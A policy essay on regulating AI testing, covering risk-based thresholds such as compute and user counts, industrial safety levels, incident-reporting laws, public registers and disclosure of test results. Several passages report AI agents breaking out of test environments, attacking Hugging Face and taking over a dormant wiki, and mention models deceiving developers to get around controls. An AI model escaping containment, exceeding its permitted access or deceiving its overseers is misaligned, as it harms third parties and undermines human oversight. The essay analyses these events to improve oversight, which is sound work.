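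Abraham and Bucknall propose matching the response to the kind of change. A new dangerous ability, or a large shift in abilities or refusals, would require a full re-evaluation. A smaller drift in behaviour would require updated documentation, and a change to a component such as the system prompt or a filter would require disclosure. They offer their thresholds only as illustrations and accept that developers may tune their models to known tests. Secret or rotating questions would make such tuning harder. Still, thresholds based on behaviour seem better than the computing threshold in the Commission's guidelines for modified general-purpose models, because a little fine-tuning can have wide effects.

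Advance approval could therefore suit narrow changes to a model already on sale, such as compression or a new filter, if the developer repeats a broad set of tests. New generations of models, and new tools that let a model do things it couldn't do before, need a new safety evaluation instead, because nobody can list in advance what will change.

Businesses that build on someone else's model also need protection from changes to it. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes that they test each update before adopting it, as they would with other software, because an update can lower accuracy or make a model refuse requests it used to accept. The CV-ranking tool's vendor could do this only if the model's provider announced the update and kept the old version running during the testing. A law could require both, with an overlap of perhaps 90 days except for urgent security fixes.

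## How to match the amount of testing to the risk

A regulator has to decide how risky each AI system is, and what evidence to base that judgment on, before it can set a testing schedule or any other part of a mandate. A monthly retest could be sensible for a diagnostic device but a waste of money for a spam filter.

### Choosing the trigger

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends picking a trigger that fits the purpose of the law. It then suggests checking how early anyone can measure the trigger, whether people agree on how to measure it, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Timing matters because a developer that learns only after release that the law covers its model can't go back and vet the training data.

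| Trigger | When it is known | Cost of checking | Easiest way round it | What it tests needlessly | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Before sale | Low for a product with one job, high for a general-purpose chatbot | Exclude the use in the instructions | Harmless tools in a listed field | Misuse that nobody intends; uses not yet on the list |
| Training compute | Before training | Low with the developer's records, high without them | Stop just below the line and spend more computation later | Large but inefficient models | Small, efficient or specialised models |
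| Measured ability | After training | High, since it takes experts and time | Use a weak test | Models whose knowledge few people could apply | Abilities that the testers didn't bring out |
| Number of users | After release | Low for a hosted product, very high for published weights | Split the product into several | Popular, harmless products | Dangerous models with few users |
| Developer revenue | Before training | Very low | Develop the model in a separate company, unless the law counts affiliates | Harmless models from rich companies | Dangerous models from start-ups |

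The number of users is a useful measure when harm grows with exposure. A companion chatbot that seriously harms one user in 10,000 each year will harm about 500 people a year if it has five million users, but probably nobody if it has 1,000. The EU's Digital Services Act sets its threshold for the largest platforms at 45 million monthly users, and the AI Act lets the Commission consider whether a model has at least 10,000 registered business users. But the number of users hardly matters for biological weapons, because one user may be enough to cause the harm.

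Opinions differ on whether rules should depend on the size of the developer. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that frontier AI laws should cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. One advantage is that such a law could cover models a company never releases. The California report is more sceptical, because a small company can build a very influential model, as China's DeepSeek did, and a general size threshold would also cover big companies in other industries that are only trying AI out. Counting only revenue from AI would exclude those big companies, but it would still miss small developers of influential models.

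The way a law combines triggers also affects which companies it covers needlessly and which dangerous models it misses. The main duties in the three American state laws apply only if a developer passes both a compute line and a revenue line. This spares more harmless companies than either line would alone, but the duties don't apply to a dangerous model if either its compute or its developer's revenue is too low. Under the EU's rules on systemic risk, meeting any one of several conditions is enough. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) uses this to argue that the rules should cover ESM3, a model that designs proteins. ESM3 took 10²⁴ operations to train, a tenth of the EU's compute line, but the Commission could still classify it as a systemic risk if it found that the model had high-impact capabilities.

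### How well compute tracks ability

Compute is the most common trigger for testing frontier models, mainly because it is easy to apply. It correlates strongly with ability for a given type of model, according to CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier*. A high compute threshold also automatically exempts small developers, because the largest training runs cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars.

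In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) measured how strongly compute correlates with performance on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam-style test, across 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Using ten times as much compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, which would raise a score from 50% to 69%. Compute accounted for 80–90% of the performance of the top models, but only 32% of the differences across all 809.

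Efficiency varied widely even within one company. After allowing for release dates, Mertens and colleagues found that models at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of their compute as those at the 10th. At that ratio, a model at the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations could match one trained with 4 × 10²⁶, well over the American threshold of 10²⁶. Compute is therefore a good way to find the models competing to be the best in the world, but it ranks the others poorly. These figures are also based on exam scores, which don't measure danger, so the link between compute and risk is probably weaker than they suggest.

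Newer training methods have further weakened the link between training compute and ability. GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but beat it at many useful tasks, according to *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends. The difference came from post-training, the stage after a model has learned from its main body of text. Epoch AI roughly estimates that new post-training methods can cut the compute needed for the main stage by a factor of ten. In its example, a developer who spends $20 million on the main stage and $2 million on post-training gets performance that would once have cost $200 million for the main stage and the same $2 million for post-training. California's law counts compute from both stages, but the total has still become a worse guide to ability.

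*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds that none of the main compute thresholds counts compute used after release, such as when a company lets a model reason for longer, or runs it many times and keeps the best answer. The paper suggests that an ability that takes 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴ in one that uses these methods. More careful counting by the developer wouldn't solve the problem, since the customer may decide how long the model reasons.

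There are also good arguments for moving the line in either direction. *The Closing Window* (2026) collects estimates that better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. An ability that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need 10²⁵ in about two years at the slowest rate and in seven months at the fastest, so a line meant to catch that ability has to come down. But a fixed line also catches more models each year as companies train bigger ones. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that about 24 models would exceed 10²⁶ operations by the end of 2026, and that 165 would exceed 10²⁵ by the end of 2028. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany have pushed for a higher EU line to ease the burden on their companies.

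A threshold set relative to the best current models would rise as they improve, without needing revision. Brundage and colleagues, for example, define a frontier model as one whose general performance is at most a year behind the best. This definition would cover many open-weight models, which trail closed ones in cyber abilities by six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. However, a model that can help someone build a weapon doesn't become safer when a better model comes out, yet a relative threshold would eventually exempt it from testing.

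Outsiders also find it hard to tell which models are over a compute threshold. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models that it estimated were trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and another 22 that it thought were below that level but couldn't rule out. Where developers published too little, it inferred the compute from test scores, and these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. A regulator can demand the developer's records, but *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) points out that there is no standard method for deciding which activities to count. For example, if a large model writes the training data for a small one, it is unclear whether the large model's compute belongs in the small one's total.

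The California report concludes that compute works best, if at all, as a cheap first filter. The experts in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) were divided on its role, but also thought that weak evaluations made it hard to rely on measured ability instead. Using both in sequence seems best. Suppose there are 1,000 new models, 50 of them above the compute threshold, and a full safety evaluation costs $1 million per model. Evaluating all of them would cost $1 billion, while evaluating only the 50 would cost $50 million. The developers of the other 950 could run a $5,000 question set on dangerous knowledge, for just under $5 million in total. If 20 of those models did well enough to need a full evaluation, the whole scheme would cost about $75 million, and it might catch a small but dangerous model. A specialised model such as ESM3 would need questions from its own field.

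### What to raise as the risk rises

A higher level can mean a larger sample, a wider range of test conditions, a more independent tester with deeper access, more frequent tests, or a harsher consequence for failing. Each addresses a different problem, so raising them all together would waste money.

A larger sample mostly helps with common errors, and it gets expensive quickly. A test on 400 cases can measure an error rate to within about five percentage points, and halving that margin takes 1,600 cases. A wider range of conditions helps when a system might work well only for typical inputs. Suppose CVs vary in language, file type, layout, kind of job and length of career, with four possibilities for each. Testing every combination would take 1,024 kinds of CV, but a well-chosen set of 16 includes every pair of possibilities, such as a scanned file in Spanish. The smaller set could miss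 a fault that appears only when three conditions occur together, which might be acceptable for a CV-ranking tool but not for a device that sets drug doses.

Independence and access matter most when a developer has a lot to lose from a bad result and outsiders couldn't otherwise discover the problem. Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels, which are one way to grade independence and access. Testing frequency should depend on how fast a system changes as well as how much harm it could do. A dangerous machine whose software never changes may need fewer retests than a moderately risky chatbot with weekly updates.

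A low-risk system that fails a test can stay in use while its developer repairs it, but a high-risk one should come off the market until it passes. If a good high-risk system fails by mistake, people who need it lose access, so the regulator should also guarantee a quick retest.

### When a larger sample isn't enough

If a regulator would accept one serious failure a year from a system that people use N times a year, the failure rate has to be below 1 in N. By the 3/n rule, showing this takes 3N trials without a serious failure. A hospital device that reads 20,000 scans a year would need 60,000 test scans, which is expensive but possible. A chatbot that answers a billion messages a day would need more than a trillion test messages, and someone would have to judge the answers.

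For severe and rare harms, a regulator therefore has to require other protections besides testing. Safeguards such as filters and human approval can stop a failure from causing harm. A gradual release limits how many people a hidden fault can affect. Monitoring can find faults that are too rare to show up in a test of practical size. If a chatbot encourages self-harm in one conversation in a million, a test of 30,000 conversations has only about a 3% chance of including a case. With ten million real conversations a day, there will be about ten cases daily, and a monitor that catches half of them should find about five on the first day.

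But in this example, monitoring finds the fault only after the chatbot has put some people at risk. For a harm such as a biological attack, monitoring has to pick up earlier signs, like repeated attempts to get round a filter, and the developer has to be able to act on them. If the weights are published, the developer can neither see these signs nor act on them. A model that poses severe risks therefore needs much stronger evidence of safety before release if its weights will be published than if it will run on its developer's servers.

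### How industrial safety sets its levels

IEC 61508 is an international standard for automatic protection systems, such as one that shuts down a chemical reactor when the pressure gets too high. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a band of acceptable failure rates. The rate is the chance of failure each time the safeguard is needed if that happens rarely, or the number of dangerous failures per hour if the safeguard works constantly. The amounts of testing in this table come from applying the 3/n rule to the highest failure rate in each band.

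| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Clean trials to show it | Dangerous failures per hour of constant use | Clean running time to show it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 30 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 34 years |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 300 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 340 years |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 34,000 years |

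Engineers choose a level by working backwards from the harm. Suppose the pressure in a reactor would rise dangerously once every ten years, and the operator will tolerate at most one explosion every 20,000 years. The shutdown system may then fail at most once in every 2,000 times it is needed, so it has to meet SIL 3. If the operator adds a separate relief valve that works nine times out of ten, the shutdown system may fail once in every 200 times, and SIL 2 is enough.

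The calculation depends partly on how often staff test the system. If a hidden fault develops in 1% of shutdown systems each year, and staff test each system once a year, a fault goes unnoticed for six months on average. At any moment about 0.5% of the systems won't work, which is within the SIL 2 band. Monthly tests reduce the figure to about 0.04%, which is within the SIL 3 band, although the standard has other requirements for SIL 3.

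This works for hardware because engineers know roughly how often valves and sensors wear out. Software doesn't wear out, and its faults are design mistakes, so IEC 61508 recommends stricter methods for designing and checking software at each higher level, rather than requiring engineers to calculate a failure rate for it. The assessor also has to be more independent at higher levels. At SIL 1, the assessor can be a colleague who didn't work on the project, but at SIL 4 it has to be a separate organisation.

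AI regulators could follow the same order of steps, starting from the harm and allowing for other safeguards before deciding how much evidence a system needs. The failure-rate bands would suit some systems with a fixed job, such as a diagnostic device, but not misuse of a frontier model. An attacker can keep trying until a filter fails, whereas reactor pressure rises regardless of whether the shutdown system is working.

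### Five systems compared

The table below is an illustration of how a regulator might apply all this. It doesn't describe any existing law.

| System | Main harm | Protocol | Tester | Schedule | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | Lost messages; scams that get through | Error rates on a few thousand recent emails | The developer | The developer decides | No special penalty |
| CV-ranking tool | Unfair rejection, often unnoticed | Impact ratios for each job at the employer's real cut-off; paired CVs; scans and hidden text | An auditor whom the regulator assigns | Before first use, every year, and after a change of model | Justify the gap, or repair and retest by a deadline |
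| Diagnostic device | Missed illness; needless treatment | Silent trial at several hospitals, then supervised use | Hospitals with no stake in the product; a public authority reviews the results | Before sale, after three months, then yearly | No sale, or a recall |
| Companion chatbot for teenagers | Encouragement of self-harm; sexual content; dependence | Simulated friendships lasting weeks; checks on samples of real conversations | An independent evaluator with child psychologists | Before release and after each major update, with constant monitoring | No users under 18 until it is repaired |
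| Frontier model | Cyberattacks; biological weapons; loss of control | Safety evaluations with and without safeguards; a safety case | The developer, then a government body or independent evaluator with deep access | During training, before release, and when it gets new tools, with constant monitoring | Stronger safeguards, or no release and limits on internal use |

The spam filter doesn't need mandatory testing, because users notice its mistakes and can easily switch to another. Rejected applicants can't do that, so the CV-ranking tool needs an outside check even though each mistake is less serious than a missed cancer. The chatbot needs long simulated conversations because dependence builds up over weeks, and a test that grades single replies would miss it.

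People who hold the four main views on testing would fill in some cells differently. Under the EU's use-based rules, the tester of the CV-ranking tool would be "the provider" instead of "an auditor whom the regulator assigns". A strict believer in use-based testing would also have trouble with the whole frontier row, since it doesn't name a use.

Amodei and others who want binding tests before release would mainly change the last cell of the frontier row, so that a government could block the model. People who would rather verify developers' own tests would let developers write the frontier protocol and would fine them for breaking it. If testing stayed voluntary, most of the schedule and consequence columns would be empty. Lawsuits would have to take the place of those rules, and the insurer of a company that makes companion chatbots might end up demanding much the same tests.

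### Systems that change level

The same model can be part of both a low-risk system and a high-risk one. Suppose a hospital connects an ordinary chatbot to its patient records and asks it to flag possible cancers. The hospital has built a diagnostic device and should test it as one, even though the model hasn't changed. It needs its own evidence on how many of its patients' cancers the system misses, but it doesn't have to repeat the developer's evaluations for cyberattacks and biological weapons, because those concern the model rather than the hospital's use of it.

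The developer's results carry over only if the model and its safeguards stay the same. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute of the original training run, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), so a change that removed the safeguards could easily fall outside a rule based on added compute. A law could instead list the events that require reassessing the level, such as a new high-risk use, a new group of users such as teenagers, fine-tuning, or a connection to tools that let the model act without approval.

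When a testing requirement depends on the number of users, testing should begin before a system reaches the threshold, because a company that waits until then will already have put many people at risk. If the threshold is a million users, the law could require testing to begin at 500,000. A chatbot that grows by 20% a month will go from 500,000 users to a million in under four months.

Someone also has to notice the change. The company that hosts a model could look for high-risk uses in its customers' requests, but Ansari notes that monitoring individual queries affects users' privacy in a way that monitoring a training run doesn't. A less intrusive option is to make customers notify the regulator before they start a high-risk use, and to penalise those who don't. When several companies supply parts of a system, the regulator should also look at the whole system. Otherwise, if one vendor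 sold a tool that summarises CVs and another sold a tool that scores the summaries, each could claim its product was low-risk.

Systems should also be able to move down a level. Brundage and colleagues suggest that regulators with enough technical knowledge could grant quick exemptions. Bertuzzi reports that experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio support letting developers in the EU rebut the presumption that a large model poses systemic risk. A developer with a large but inefficient model could use inexpensive question sets to show that it lacks dangerous knowledge, and the regulator could spend the time saved on a smaller model that scored higher.

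## Sharing results through incident databases and public registers

A regulator can't move a system to a different risk level without knowing how it has behaved in use, and the companies that build or use the system have most of that information. Governments try to get this information by requiring reports when something goes wrong and by keeping registers of which systems exist.

### What companies must report

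The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. If the CV-ranking tool unlawfully rejected women, that could be a serious incident even if nobody was physically hurt.

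The European Commission's *Article 73* page gives the reporting rules for high-risk systems. The provider must report an incident as soon as it finds that its system caused it or reasonably might have, and normally no later than 15 days after the provider (or in some cases the deployer) becomes aware of it. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The first report can be incomplete. The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault, and it must tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could obscure the cause.

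Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code of Practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a guide by the law firm act legal, points out that these commitments apply throughout a model's life, including before release. This matters because one of the models that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased.

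The three American state laws define a "critical safety incident" in much the same way as one another. Latham & Watkins compares their deadlines.

| Law | What counts | Deadline | Who receives the report | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The four kinds of harm above | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or a widespread infringement | The national authority where it happened, or the AI Office for systems it supervises | No duty to publish reports |
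| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Similar harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches under the code | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | The AI Office | No duty to publish reports |
| California SB 53 | Death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control; catastrophic harm; dangerous deception of the developer | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services | A yearly anonymised summary |
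| New York RAISE Act | Much the same as California | 72 hours; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | The new office in the Department of Financial Services | A yearly report from that office |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | 72 hours; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | The state emergency agency and the Attorney General | A yearly anonymised summary from 2029 |

The text that the Illinois General Assembly passed gives a developer 72 hours to report an incident, starting when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe one has occurred. Members of the public can report incidents too. The reports are exempt from freedom-of-information requests, so outsiders may see only the yearly summary. With only a few large developers and perhaps one or two incidents a year, a properly anonymised summary might contain almost nothing.

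### Near misses fall below the threshold

The attack on Hugging Face would probably not have been reportable in Illinois. Nobody is known to have died or been injured, and the damage was presumably far below the $1 billion threshold for a catastrophe. The attack would have been reportable only if the models had also deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, in a way that materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

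OpenAI disclosed the attack to the EU's AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) concludes that the AI Act covered this incident but may not cover future ones. Defining incidents by harm makes reporting depend partly on luck, since a model that breaks out of a test without causing damage has shown the same weakness as one that causes it.

OpenAI also filed a report after its agents took over a dormant German wiki. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that this met the act's definition. He suggests that OpenAI may have reported it anyway because it had just promised to disclose more and because the code states that a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing". The Commission would not reveal when it received the report or which rule the report fell under, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI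 filed it promptly. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information in November, including how many incidents had happened and what the companies had changed in response. The existing reports were presumably incomplete, since the Commission had to ask for the number of incidents.

Reports of near misses would give regulators much more data. Suppose AI agents break out of their test environments 30 times a year across the industry, and one breakout in 300 causes serious harm. A law that requires reports only of serious harm would produce about one report every ten years. If breakouts doubled to 60 a year, a regulator that received reports of all of them would see the increase within a year, while one that received reports only of serious harm might not notice it for a decade.

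Under the code, as Hennis explains, a developer must already reassess its safety framework if serious incidents or near misses suggest that its risks are no longer acceptable. But the code's reporting commitment covers only serious incidents, so the developer can keep near misses to itself. Singer and colleagues want California to make sure companies report enough about serious incidents. A brief quarterly list of near misses would take little extra work, provided the law didn't punish companies for reporting many, since a company that monitors its agents closely will find more of them than one that hardly looks.

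Reports can also go to different authorities. Article 73 limits the reporting duty for AI medical devices to breaches of fundamental rights, because device law has its own reporting system. If a device misses a cancer, the report goes to the medical regulator. Under a change the European Parliament and Council made in July, reports on systems that the AI Office supervises go to that office, which passes them on to the provider's home country. Someone will have to combine these reports to see how AI fails across Europe.

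### Databases built from news reports

Until official reports build up, researchers rely mainly on two public databases. The AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020, is run by a non-profit called the Responsible AI Collaborative. Anyone can submit an article or other account of an AI system causing harm or nearly doing so. Editors check the submissions and group those about the same event under one number. The numbering passed 1,000 in 2025. Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 new incidents for 2024, 56% more than for 2023.

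The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is largely automatic. Software scans news from around the world, picks out articles about harm from AI and groups those that seem to describe the same event. This produces far more entries than the AI Incident Database, which added about 19 a month in 2024. The European Commission searched 3,791 of the monitor's incidents for its review of the AI Act. They covered 17 months, or about 223 a month. Both counts are defensible, but they differ by a factor of almost 12 because the methods differ, so neither measures how much harm AI does.

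Both databases also depend on what journalists cover. If newspapers assign twice as many reporters to AI, the number of recorded incidents can rise even if AI causes no more harm. A fake video of a celebrity may get hundreds of articles, while a formula that underpays thousands of benefit claimants by a few euros a week may get none.

Incident databases can show that a kind of failure happens and how it happens, and a single well-documented case is enough for that. Someone designing a test for companion chatbots could read every entry about self-harm, see how the conversations developed, and write test conversations that follow the same course. The databases are much less useful for deciding whether companion chatbots are more dangerous than hiring tools.

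### Crash reports for automated vehicles

Compulsory reporting reduces dependence on journalists. In the United States, for example, the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, has required companies since 2021 to report certain crashes involving driverless cars and driver-assistance systems, which steer and brake while a human supervises. A crash can count if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact, so a company can't avoid reporting because the system switched off just before the crash.

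NHTSA's first figures for driver assistance covered July 2021 to mid-May 2022 and listed 392 crashes, of which Tesla had reported 273 and Honda 90. These counts don't show that Tesla's system was more dangerous, because the data didn't include how many cars used each system or how far they had driven with it on. Tesla's cars also send crash data to the company automatically, whereas other makers often rely on customers to report crashes. NHTSA warned against using the figures to compare manufacturers.

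The invented figures below show how much these two gaps can matter.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported crashes | 270 | 90 |
| Miles driven with the system on | 3 billion | 600 million |
| Reported crashes per 100 million miles | 9 | 15 |
| Share of its crashes that the company hears about | 90% | 30% |
| Estimated real crashes per 100 million miles | 10 | 50 |

Company A could have three times as many incident reports as Company B even though Company B's system crashes five times as often. An AI incident law could prevent misleading comparisons like this by requiring developers to report usage every quarter, such as the number of conversations or agent tasks, and to describe how they find out about failures. EU and American state reporting rules don't do this.

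Crash counts and miles driven together make it possible to compare driverless cars with human drivers. In 2025, researchers at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, compared its crashes over 56.7 million miles with estimates for human drivers in the same areas. They found that Waymo's cars had about 85% fewer crashes that caused a suspected serious injury or worse. The company was studying itself, but anyone could check its crash counts against the official reports. The distance was well short of the 275 million miles that RAND thought a developer would need to learn much about deaths.

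Companies can leave important facts out of compulsory reports. In October 2023, another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise driverless car in San Francisco. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise's first reports to the regulator, NHTSA, left out the dragging. The company later paid NHTSA $1.5 million, as well as a $500,000 criminal fine over a false report. An AI incident law therefore needs to penalize false reports and require companies to keep the underlying records, so that investigators can check the reports against them.

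Changes to the reporting rules can also distort a trend. In June 2025 NHTSA extended the deadline for reporting the most serious crashes from one day to five and stopped requiring reports of some less serious driver-assistance crashes. The total could therefore fall after that date even if the systems got no safer.

### Why pilots report their own mistakes

Near misses are harder to record than crashes, because often only the people who made the mistake know about them. Aviation solved this problem after TWA Flight 514 descended too early on its approach to Washington in December 1974 and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly escaped. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's pilots.

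The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the next year, but pilots were reluctant to confess to an agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA took over the job of collecting the reports, and its Aviation Safety Reporting System has since received more than two million. Several features seem to have made it work:

- NASA has no power to punish anyone, and it removes names and other identifying details before adding a report to the database.
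- A pilot who broke a rule by accident and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, though not after a crime or an accident.
- Former pilots and air traffic controllers read the reports and send out alerts about urgent hazards.
- Thousands of crews fly the same aircraft into the same airports, so one crew's mistake is useful to many others.

The last condition partly holds for AI. Developers train models in similar ways and run agents in similar test environments, so a breakout at one company is a useful warning to the rest. The other conditions are harder to meet. No US agency plays NASA's role for AI. CAISI has the expertise, but it belongs to the Commerce Department, which forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June, so developers might hesitate to tell CAISI about their mistakes.

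Anonymity is also difficult because there are so few AI developers. Once NASA removes the airline's name from a report about a missed altitude, hundreds of crews could have written it. But readers of a report that a thousand agents escaped from a test and attacked another company would immediately know it was about OpenAI. AI engineers would also be reporting their employer's secrets, whereas pilots get personal protection for reporting their own mistakes.

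Confidential reporting seems a better fit for the people who use AI systems. Tens of thousands of nurses, recruiters and benefits officers see these systems fail, and a nurse could describe a missed sepsis alert without revealing which hospital it happened in. For frontier developers, a more realistic version would be a neutral body that shares technical details among the companies' safety teams and publishes only the lessons. Neither should replace compulsory reports of serious harm. Aviation has separate investigators for accidents, and NASA's confidential reporting system doesn't protect pilots from penalties for accidents. Voluntary reports also can't show how often mistakes happen, because nobody knows what share of them pilots report.

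### The EU's register of high-risk systems

Incident reports are easier to interpret if people know which systems are in use. The EU is building a database for this, and the European Commission has a prototype page online, the *High-Risk AI Systems Database*.

The European Commission's *Article 49* requires providers of most Annex III systems to register before they sell the system or put it to use. Public authorities must also register their use of one, but private companies don't have to. The public will be able to see that the CV-ranking tool exists and which member states the vendor sells it in, but not which private employers use it. The duty doesn't cover AI in products such as medical devices, and countries register critical-infrastructure systems in national lists.

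The European Commission's *Annex VIII* lists what providers enter in the register for a high-risk system, including its purpose, a short description of its data and logic, whether it is still on the market, any certificate from a notified body, the declaration that it meets the act's requirements, and the instructions for use. There is no field for test results, but some will probably appear anyway because providers have to state the system's accuracy in the instructions. Public authorities add summaries of their assessments of how the system affects rights and privacy.

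Systems for police, migration and border control go in a closed section of the register that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. Even there, providers leave out the description of data and logic, the certificates and the instructions. These systems are among those that can do the most damage to a person's rights, so secrecy harms the public more here than elsewhere. There is a fair argument for hiding how a particular system works, because people could otherwise learn to evade it, but a weaker one for hiding that a police force uses it.

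Records of trials in real conditions are closed too, unless the provider agrees to open them, according to the European Commission's *Article 71*. A provider could run a trial that goes badly, drop the product, and leave competitors to repeat the mistake. Unpublished drug trials caused a similar problem in medicine, which is one reason many countries now require companies to register drug trials publicly.

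In the July amendments, the European Parliament and Council kept registration for providers that claim the Article 6(3) exemption but deleted two fields. These providers no longer have to summarise why they think the system isn't high-risk, or list the countries where they sell it. They still have to state which condition of the exemption they rely on. Suppose a company sells software that sorts exam papers and claims that this is only a "narrow procedural task". The public will see the claim but not the reasoning, so a teacher who suspects that the software also affects marks will have little to challenge. A national authority can demand the full assessment, but it has to suspect a problem first. Filling in the deleted fields would have taken each provider almost no extra work, because it still has to write the assessment.

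Providers and authorities enter all this information themselves. Uuk reports that The Future Society and other groups made a related complaint about frontier models in a November open letter to EU leaders. They argued that the strictest duties depend on companies' own declarations, and that the EU should build the capacity to check claims about things like compute and test results.

### How complete government registers are

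Public registers will probably be missing many entries, judging by existing ones. Britain has a standard form for public bodies to describe their algorithmic tools, and the government made it compulsory for central departments in February 2024. By January 2025 there were only 33 published records, according to the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee. In a National Audit Office survey of 87 public bodies, 37% had deployed AI by late 2023, and many more were testing or planning it. Nobody knew how many records there should have been, so the register's completeness is unknown.

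In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 national government organisations which AI systems they were using or trying out. They named 433. Only 5% of these, or about 22, were in the public algorithm register, which had opened in December 2022. The comparison is a little harsh, because some of the 433 were experiments and registration wasn't a legal duty. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems they were using.

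The EU's database should do better because it will be compulsory, with possible fines, but the British experience shows that a compulsory rule isn't enough if nobody checks compliance. Governments could bar public bodies from paying for a high-risk system until the contract includes its register number. They could also repeat the Dutch survey every year to find out what the register leaves out.

MIT's AI Risk Repository is a catalogue of risks rather than a register of systems. It opened in 2024 with more than 700 risks that researchers had collected from 43 earlier frameworks and classifications, and it has grown since. It sorts them by cause and by subject, such as discrimination or misinformation. Testers can use it to check whether a protocol has overlooked a whole type of harm. It doesn't record whether the harm has ever happened or which products might cause it, and a risk that many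 documents mention isn't necessarily common.

### How much of a test to publish

None of these registers and databases requires full test results, although New York City makes employers post summaries of their hiring audits. The case for publishing full results is that outsiders can find mistakes that the developer and its auditor missed. A score of 95% could come from a demanding test or an easy one, and a reader who can see the questions and answers can tell which. Publication also lets customers compare products and saves other testers from repeating work.

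Security is the strongest reason to withhold information from test results. The full record of a biological safety evaluation might include correct answers to dangerous questions, and that of a hacking test might include an exploit for software that millions of people still use. Security justifies withholding those answers and exploits, but rarely the score, the number of attempts or the tester's conclusion.

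The trade secrets argument for withholding material is more mixed. Test results usually reveal little about how a company built its model, but a competitor might use detailed records of the model's reasoning to train its own. Companies can also claim trade secrecy to hide embarrassing results, so a regulator should be able to see what was redacted and reject the redaction.

Gaming is a problem for questions that testers plan to use again. Testers could publish a random sample of the questions and keep the rest secret. Suppose a tester publishes 200 of a test's 1,000 questions. If a later model gets 90% of the published questions right but only 70% of the secret ones, the gap is far larger than chance would explain, and the tester knows to ignore the higher score. Outsiders can use the published questions to judge the test's quality. The tester could release the remaining questions when the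 test is no longer used.

These arguments favour showing different people different amounts, an approach known as tiered disclosure. The table is one way to do it.

| Who sees it | What they see | When |
|---|---|---|
| The public | The version, the tester and the method; the main results and sample sizes; what the developer held back and why | At release |
| Customers | Known failures; results for their kind of use; notices of incidents | Before they buy, and after any important change |
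| Approved researchers and auditors | Secret questions, full outputs and faults that the developer hasn't yet repaired | On request, under confidentiality rules |
| The regulator | Everything, including exploits and answers about weapons | When the tests finish |

Some of the withheld information can also be published later. Security researchers who find a software flaw often give the company about 90 days to fix it before they publish the details. A law could treat test failures the same way, with an exception for knowledge that stays dangerous, such as how to make a weapon.

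Illinois has part of such a system. A developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. It must also keep the unredacted version for at least five years. Oddly, Illinois lets the developer's hired auditor see more than the Attorney General can.

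### From an incident to a new test

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes incident reporting as an early-warning system that should help authorities spot harmful patterns. A warning is useful only if it leads someone to change something, such as a test, a safeguard or the system's risk level.

Suppose a city uses AI to rank emergency calls by urgency, which is a high-risk use under Annex III. A man having a stroke calls with slurred speech, the system gives him a low priority, and he dies. The provider has at most ten days to report the death and must not change the system in a way that could hide the cause. The authority has seven days from receiving the report to take appropriate measures, which could include suspending the system.

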